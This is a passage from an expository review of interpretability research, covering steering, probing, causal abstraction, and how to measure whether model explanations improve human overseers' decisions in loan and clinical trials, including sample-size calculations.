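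The model used the information that marked these errors, unlike the copy in unit 2. When Liu erased that information, the model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas erasing random information had almost no effect. The direction that separated these errors from correct answers was largely the same as the one that separated wrong answers in general from right ones. The model apparently needed the same activations to answer questions at all, so an overseer could not remove the error without damaging something else. Steering works better for refusal, which has an almost entirely separate direction.

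The most effective correction in Liu's study was to take the most common of ten answers to each question, which raised accuracy by 7.4 points on new questions and required no knowledge of the model's internals. A probe for wrong answers helped somewhat in deciding when to withhold an answer. It gave correct answers higher scores than wrong ones 61% of the time, more often than the other measures of uncertainty that Liu tested, which used a single answer. Both methods change how the model is used, and a correlation is enough for that.

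### Predicting where steering will work

The information in a layer's activations can predict whether steering that layer will work, if it is measured the right way. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that a trained probe could identify a concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering the early layers had no effect. Billa then replaced the probe with the model's own final step, which turns activations into a probability for each possible next word. Applied to an earlier layer, this step shows whether the activations there already point to the right word.

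Across 24 pairs of simple concepts and five models, this test's highest accuracy at any layer predicted how strongly steering could change the output, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Steering Gemma at the layer selected with the test made it continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer, a common choice, had no effect. In terms of usable information, the probe measures what a researcher can extract from the activations, while Billa's test measures what the model's output step can extract.

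Some of the correlation comes from concepts that the output step could not read at all and that steering, predictably, failed to change. Without these concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 for two of the models but stayed at 0.84 or higher for the other three. The test also covered only one-word answers, so it may be less helpful for errors that develop over a long passage of reasoning, like those Liu studied.

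Other researchers have found no fixed relation between the best layer for probing and the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) argues that, in multimodal models, probes work best once a representation is complete, while steering works best earlier, before the output word is settled. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found the opposite order in one speech model. Probes identified the speaker's sex best at layer 9, but steering worked best at layer 23, and the correlation between probing and steering results across layers was 0.004. For age in a different speech model, probing worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, with a correlation of 0.64. An overseer can use a probe to choose which layers to try first, but still has to test the change.

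### Causal-mechanical explanations of networks

Some researchers conclude that an explanation of a network should describe its actual mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* and contrast it with Salmon's statistical-relevance model. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, its explanations must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, give a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and make predictions that could turn out false. A reasoning trace fails the first condition because it comes from the whole system that repeatedly runs the network to produce text.

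Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. "The output copies unit 2" is behaviourally faithful because it predicts every output of the first tiny network, but it is not explanatorily faithful because it describes a step that never happens.

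They adopt three tests for whether activations represent something:

- The activations must carry information about it, which a probe can check.
- The network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse.
- Someone must be able to make the network misrepresent it, for example by patching in activations from another input.

Unit 2 passes the first test and fails the others when nothing reads it. The either-unit network is harder to classify. Fixing unit 1 at "off" never makes the output wrong, so the network doesn't seem to use that unit. But switching unit 1 on while the input is off makes the network respond as if the input were on, so unit 1 passes the third test.

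Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, connects this work with the new mechanists in biology. A researcher breaks a task into smaller operations, finds the parts of the network that perform them, and then tries to reassemble the mechanism. In one of Rabiza's examples, researchers at OpenAI studied how an image classifier detects curves. They worked out an algorithm from the network's parts and set out to rebuild it in a new network. Rebuilding is a demanding test because a copy that fails to detect curves must be missing something. But even a working copy could still include parts that play no role in detecting curves, like the blue chalk in Hitchcock's objection to Salmon.

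### Compression as a test of explanations

One way to remove idle parts is to prefer shorter explanations. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give formulas for several qualities of a good explanation. Accuracy is P(x|E), the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data x. Simplicity can be the number of bits it takes to state E. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

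log P(x|E) − k(E),

where k(E) is its complexity.

Suppose the first lender makes 100 decisions, and a rule about either income or postcode takes 20 bits to state. The income rule predicts every decision with certainty, so it scores 0 − 20 = −20. The postcode rule gives each decision a probability of 90% or 10%, which incurs a penalty of 47 bits over the 100 decisions, so it scores −67. Adding a 10-bit clause about postcode to the income rule would not improve its predictions, so its score would fall to −30.

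Compression can't distinguish between two factors that always occur together. If postcode matched income perfectly, the postcode rule and the income rule would both score −20. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count success on later data, which they call fruitfulness, as a further quality of a good explanation. Data from the lender's second town, where the postcode rule fails, would distinguish the two rules.

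They also give credit for explaining observations together. Suppose ten borderline applications get the same decision, and the proposed explanation is that one hidden setting makes the model either approve them all or refuse them all, with equal probability. Treated separately, the ten decisions have a combined probability of 1 in 1,024. The shared setting raises that to 1 in 2, an improvement of 9 bits.

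Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the same idea to whole networks. They divide the cost of describing a model's behaviour into two parts:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation).

The first part is the length of the explanation, and the second is the length of the corrections needed to recover what the model does. The method searches for the shortest explanation whose error is within a set limit. The explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does.

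The result depends on which cases count towards the error. On ordinary inputs, "the output copies unit 2" needs no corrections and is as short as the true explanation. It needs corrections only when the cases include some in which a person has switched a unit by hand. Gauderis and colleagues allow for both kinds of test, but an overseer who plans to change the network needs the one with interventions.

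### Several mechanisms that fit one network

Causal abstraction makes such tests precise. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and maps each of its variables to activations in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations.

Suppose a network reads the lender's two income codes and approves an application when they match. One candidate algorithm checks whether both codes are A and whether both are B, and approves if either is true. To test it, the researcher runs the network on a form with codes A and B, which it refuses, and on a second form with codes A and A, which it approves. She then copies the activations that supposedly hold the answer to "are both codes A?" from the second run into the first. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now approve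 the first form. Interchange accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct, and 100% is a perfect match.

More than one algorithm can match the same network perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several places. They also found many parts of the network that could compute the function on their own, and more than one consistent interpretation of the same part.

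Some of this variety is harmless. If a signal passes unchanged through two layers, a researcher can locate it in either, and a repair will work in either place. Different algorithms can also match the same network, which is more troubling. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, but perfect interchange accuracy is evidently not enough to identify it. They report a similar problem in real research, where two groups proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Preferring the shorter explanation would settle some of these disputes, but not when the explanations are equally short.

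Nobody can check every possible mechanism in a large language model, so it is unclear how often more than one fits. A researcher who stops at the first mechanism that fits will not learn whether others fit too.

Whether this matters depends on the repair. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation only has to support accurate predictions or successful changes. That is enough for an overseer who wants one reliable way to produce a behaviour. In the either-unit network, she can turn the output on if she knows that unit 1 does so. But deleting unit 1 will not keep the output off, because unit 2 also turns it on, so to remove a behaviour she has to find everything that can produce it.

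### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability research by the actions it makes possible. An insight into a model is actionable if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose beyond interpretability itself. They suggest two criteria: concreteness, or how precisely the research specifies an action, and validation, or how well it shows that the action works. "This could help make models safer" scores low on both, while a method for changing a particular fact a model has learned scores high if it comes with tests of whether the change holds and leaves other facts intact.

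Orgad and colleagues give examples of several of the corrections an overseer might make. For retraining, researchers have found mislabelled examples using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's performance. In robot learning, the same approach identified harmful demonstrations and gave the best results to date with only 33% of the original training data. An organisation can change the conditions of use by passing a question to another system when there are signs of uncertainty inside the model. The main example of an internal change is model editing. Orgad and colleagues also mention work that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, without changing the model.

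They want researchers to compare these methods with ordinary alternatives as well as with one another. In the AxBench benchmark, prompting and retraining often controlled language models better than interpretability-based methods did. If a one-line instruction corrects an error as well as a steering vector does, the overseer has little reason to study the activations for that purpose.

Orgad and colleagues argue that practical success is also evidence that an insight is true. The editing experiments show that this evidence can be weak, because an action can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Early editing methods used tracing to choose a layer, and they worked, but Hase and colleagues found that tracing had almost nothing to do with their success. Wang and Veitch changed a model's truthfulness just as well at random places as at 16 probed heads. Orgad and colleagues partly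 address this problem with a further test, specificity, which requires that the proposed component account for the behaviour better than alternatives do and that changing it leave other behaviour intact. The 16 probed heads would fail the first requirement.

The computer scientist David Bau defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is necessary and ask only that the field as a whole keep track of what its findings make possible. One of their own examples supports Bau. In 2021, researchers described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory that looks up stored associations. The finding did not imply any particular action, but it helped inspire the editing methods that Orgad and colleagues now count among the field's practical successes.

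## Testing explanations on overseers

An explanation can correctly identify what caused a decision and still not help the overseer who reads it. She may already know the cause, misread the explanation, or trust it when she shouldn't. To find out whether it improves her decisions, researchers have to give it to some overseers, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups decide. They can also estimate in advance how much improvement is possible.

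### How much an explanation could add

Guo and colleagues start by specifying the decision. The overseer doesn't know the state s, chooses an action a from a set of actions, and receives a payoff u(a, s). In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy, and the state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.5 either way.

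An ideal agent knows all the true probabilities and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If she sees information V about each case, her average payoff is

R_V = average over v of [max over a of E(u(a, s) | V = v)].

If she sees nothing, she has to take the same action every time, and her average payoff is R_∅. Writing X for everything in the case file, the most that anyone can gain from the file is

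Δ = R_X − R_∅.

Guo and colleagues call this the theoretic value of explanation, although it is the same for every explanation. They proved that an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation she could compute herself, so R_X is also an upper limit for people who have the explanation.

People already capture some of this value without help. Let A be the decisions they make without the explanation, and R_A the payoff of an ideal agent who sees only those decisions. The part that people do not already capture is

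Δ_complementary = R_X − R_A.

The last quantity is the causal effect of showing the explanation. If people's average payoff is B with the explanation and B₀ without it, then

Δ_behavioural = B − B₀.

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 loan refusals, 30 of which were wrong. She upholds or overrides each one and scores a point when she is right. Upholding all of them would score 70, and an ideal reader of the files would score 90, so the files can add at most 0.20 points per case. Without explanations, she overrides 18 of the wrong refusals and 12 of the correct ones, which scores 76. An ideal agent who saw only her decisions could do no better than copy them, so R_A is 0.76 and the possible gain is 0.14. If she scores 80 with explanations, their behavioural value is 0.04, a little over a quarter of the possible gain.

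The framework also includes a related score, R_Z − R_∅, which is what an ideal agent would gain from seeing the explanation Z alone. Suppose this is 0.06 for the refused applications. If the explanations mostly point to errors that the overseer already catches, an ideal agent given both her decisions and the explanations might score only 0.01 higher than one given her decisions alone. The overseer herself can still gain more than 0.01 if an explanation prompts her to check a payslip she had overlooked in the file.

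These quantities, unlike a count of bits, depend on what is at stake. The suspicious reasoning traces in the letter-writing example carried information about rule violations but never changed the best guess, so they have no value to an overseer who scores a point for each correct guess. Suppose instead that she loses 1 point for each letter she checks and 5 for each violation she misses. Without the traces, her best option is to check nothing, which loses her an average of 0.5 points per letter. With them, she checks only the suspicious fifth of the letters and loses an average of 0.4.

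Estimating R_X is difficult when the cases are texts or images, because each one is unique and an agent who had memorised the past cases would seem to know every answer. Guo and colleagues group similar cases together and choose a grouping that works about as well on cases held back from the calculation. The ceiling therefore depends partly on the grouping. It can also be too low if the overseer knows something that isn't in the file, such as from having met the applicant. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether her decisions improve on what an ideal agent could do with the file alone.

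### Three tasks, and a heatmap of random words

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two existing experiments and one of their own. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) describes one of the existing experiments, in which online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. A simple model classified 87% of held-out reviews correctly, whereas earlier research had found that people do no better than chance. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. Some saw a heatmap shading the ten words the model weighted most heavily, others saw a heatmap of randomly chosen words, and others saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive.

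The other existing experiment asked people whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The new one was an audit in which the overseer had to say whether a language model had learned from toxic comments.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| | Similar examples | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| | Random heatmap | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
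| Sentiment, books | Four kinds | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Sentiment, beers | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Toxicity audit | One or two sparse features | 0.00 |
| | Three sparse features | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) |
| | Five sparse features | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) |

The random heatmap contained no information about which words had mattered to the model, yet it produced a benefit of 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the real heatmap. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on the explanation's content. The remaining 0.03 is about as large as the margin of error on each estimate, so the content may have contributed very little.

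People probably just trusted the model more when it came with highlighted words. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) explains Lai and Tan's result this way, noting that their model was far better than the people, so indiscriminate trust improved accuracy. Explanations had no such benefit in the 2020 paper's own experiment. Suppose someone is right 50% of the time when she ignores the model and 87% of the time when she follows it. If the share of cases in which she follows it rises by 19 percentage points, her accuracy rises by 7 points, even if she has learned nothing about the reviews. With a model that was right only 40% of the time, the same increase in trust would lower her accuracy by about 2 points.

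In the sentiment task, an ideal agent who already had people's unaided decisions would have gained almost nothing from also seeing the explanation, for nearly every combination of explanation and dataset. Guo and colleagues note that doing this calculation beforehand would have predicted the disappointing result. The deception task had far more room for improvement, since people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value.

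The audit used two models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones. The overseer saw a prompt, one model's output, and descriptions of up to five sparse features from that model's activations. An ideal agent could get nearly all the available value from three features. The actual overseer gained only 0.02 from three features and 0.04 from five, well short of the available value. The explanations would have received a high information score, but no one could have predicted from that score how poorly the overseer would use them.

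The overseer in the audit was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the feature descriptions. The researchers told it that it was a security analyst only in the prompt that included features. This wording probably made little difference, because accuracy did not rise when the prompt included only one feature. But no condition used random features, so some of the 0.04 increase might be unrelated to what the features described.

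### Averages over many experiments

Guo and colleagues support their doubts about explanations by citing a meta-analysis of "370 studies", but 370 is the number of effect sizes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected these from 106 experiments in 74 papers, and 142 came from conditions with explanations. On average, people working with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI system alone, whichever did better. That shortfall was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

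Nobody assigned the 106 experiments in this comparison to include or omit explanations, so those that included them may have used harder tasks or less experienced participants. The meta-analysis shows that explanations were not statistically relevant to performance across experiments, but it does not show that adding an explanation has no effect.

A newer meta-analysis avoids the problem by comparing groups within the same experiments. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared people who saw only an AI system's prediction with people who also saw an explanation, with 7,706 participants in total. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.16. If individuals' accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, that would be an improvement of about one percentage point.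 The effect was 0.28 in experiments at high risk of bias, but 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The effect did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

Individual experiments fit this average. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people outperformed the AI system about as often with neutral explanations as with its prediction alone, and less often with explanations written to persuade. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the prediction first and then the explanation. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the prediction was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was right.

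The averages hide a difference that depends on whether the people or the AI system performed better alone. Adding people made results worse by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI system was better, but the combination beat both by 0.46 when the people were better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI system was right 73% of the time on two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI system. If so, a lender might gain more from choosing experienced overseers than from improving its explanations.

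Most of these experiments asked people a question about the world, such as whether a review was fake. Haag excluded experiments in which people predicted the model's output or saw explanations only after finishing a task. The small average therefore does not apply to predicting the model's output, where explanations have sometimes helped a lot. It may also miss benefits that take longer to appear. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to Vaccaro and colleagues, argues that many experiments give people too little opportunity to learn how to work with the system.

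### Trials with clinicians

An explanation is most valuable to an overseer when the model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw predictions from a standard model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for three others. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

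On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations therefore showed the fault correctly, but the clinicians did not act on it.

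The apparent improvement of 2.3 points had a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The result is therefore consistent with explanations recovering more than half of the loss or making it slightly worse, but not with such explanations fully protecting clinicians from a biased model.

A more recent trial looks more favourable to explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups that diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked without help. The other three used GPT-4, which gave one group a single diagnosis, another a list of five possible diagnoses, and the third a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw only a single diagnosis.

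Part of that gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the accuracy of its diagnoses from 75% to 80%. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model was equally accurate in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant effect. But this restriction also removed many of the cases in which help could have made a difference. An analysis that included all the cases and adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning.

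They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 80.0% of the time if they saw the list and 30.4% if they saw the reasoning. But those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation followed it 30.6% of the time. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct advice.

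Heatmaps have done less well in other medical research. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found only eight studies at low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI system's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

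### A trial with three arms

None of these clinical trials included an uninformative explanation, so they can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation at all. A sound trial would show every overseer the case and the model's output, and randomly assign each to receive no explanation, the real one, or an uninformative one that looked just as convincing. The gap between the real and uninformative explanations measures the value of the content, and the gap between the uninformative explanation and none measures everything else, such as added trust or time spent on the case. For Lai and Tan's heatmaps, these gaps were 0.03 and 0.07, respectively.

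Researchers have made uninformative explanations in several ways. Lai and Tan highlighted random words. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reused explanations written for other cases and had language models judge how large a prediction error was. The models were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with one from another case. Their average confidence rose with both kinds of explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the contributions that an explanation assigned to different features, so that clinicians saw faulty reasons for a recommended insulin dose.

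An explanation taken from another case may include an income that isn't on the form, and the overseer will notice. A shuffled explanation can mislead her, for example by listing a high income as a reason against the applicant, and a real explanation would then look good merely by comparison. For loan decisions, the researchers could use the explanation from another applicant who got the same decision and whose form has similar entries.

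The trial should also include enough cases in which the model is wrong, and report them separately. *Show me the evidence* (2026) did this in a fact-checking experiment where each participant saw both correct and incorrect advice. Otherwise, the overall score can depend on how often the model is wrong. Suppose an explanation raises the overseer's accuracy by 3 points when the model is right and lowers it by 6 when the model is wrong. In a test with equal numbers of each, the explanation lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on average. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same explanation raises average accuracy by 2.1 points, even though it makes the overseer worse at catching errors.

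Predicting, contesting and correcting need separate measures, because they are different decisions with different payoffs.

| Task | What the overseer doesn't know | What she does | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | The model's output on a changed case | Forecasts the output | Share of forecasts that are right |
| Contesting | Whether a decision contains a planted fault, and which one | Accepts the decision or challenges it on a stated ground | Faults challenged on the right ground, minus a penalty for unfounded challenges |
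| Correcting | Which change would stop an error | Chooses a change to the model or its use | Errors removed on new cases, minus new errors caused |

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) offers a useful design for testing prediction. Participants learned to predict a simulated classifier's outputs over 20 trials with feedback, then made 20 more predictions without it. The researchers also varied how accurately a heatmap marked the region the classifier used, from 55% to 100%. If people use the content of an explanation, their predictions should improve as the explanation becomes more accurate.

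To test whether overseers can contest decisions, the researchers have to plant the faults themselves, so that they know the right answer. They might enter some applicants in the wrong income band and apply the six-point deduction for women to others. They also need to ask for the ground of each challenge, because an overseer who disputes the address of an applicant in the wrong income band has spotted a bad decision, but her complaint would fail.

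To test whether overseers can correct the model, the researchers apply the change each overseer chose and run the altered model on cases that nobody has seen. An audit like the one for toxic comments tests only whether an overseer recognises the problem, and she might still choose a repair that fails or causes new errors.

A single combined score could hide serious failures. At the first lender, an explanation that cited postcode would score well on forecasts about the town's usual applicants but badly on contesting and correcting.

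### How many decisions a trial needs

Researchers usually want a trial to have 80% power at the 5% level. If the explanation really has the expected effect, they will then find a statistically significant difference in four trials out of five. If it has none, they will find one by chance in only one trial out of twenty. To detect a change in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

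independent decisions. For a rise from 70% to 75%, this is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 decisions per arm.

Comparing the real explanation with an uninformative one takes many more decisions. If the uninformative explanation raises accuracy to 73%, distinguishing that from 75% takes about 7,500 decisions per arm. With 240 judgements per arm, *Quality Without Usefulness* could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Its finding that real and uninformative explanations worked equally well is therefore weak evidence, even setting aside its use of language models as judges.

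Decisions by the same person are correlated, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions as it would if they were independent. With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the trial needs about 2,440 decisions per arm, or 122 people rather than 63. Spitzer and colleagues had between 23 and 30 radiologists per arm. In a trial of that size, an effect tends to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated it, so the true benefit of the reasoning may be smaller than 7.2 points.

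Larger trials are feasible when the task doesn't require experts. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected 7,455 decisions from 693 people, who judged whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The analysis accounted for repeated decisions by the same person. It also let an explanation's effect differ between human and AI texts, because some explanations in a pilot had seemed to favour the answer "human". When the task is to correct a model, each overseer may produce only one repair, so a trial that scores repairs only as successes or failures could need 1,250 people per arm.

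A small pilot without explanations can show whether such a trial is worth running. If overseers are right 70% of the time and an ideal reader of the same files would be right only 72%, no explanation could raise their accuracy by more than two percentage points. Detecting a gain that small would take about 8,000 decisions per arm, and the lender would do better to give its overseers more informative files.
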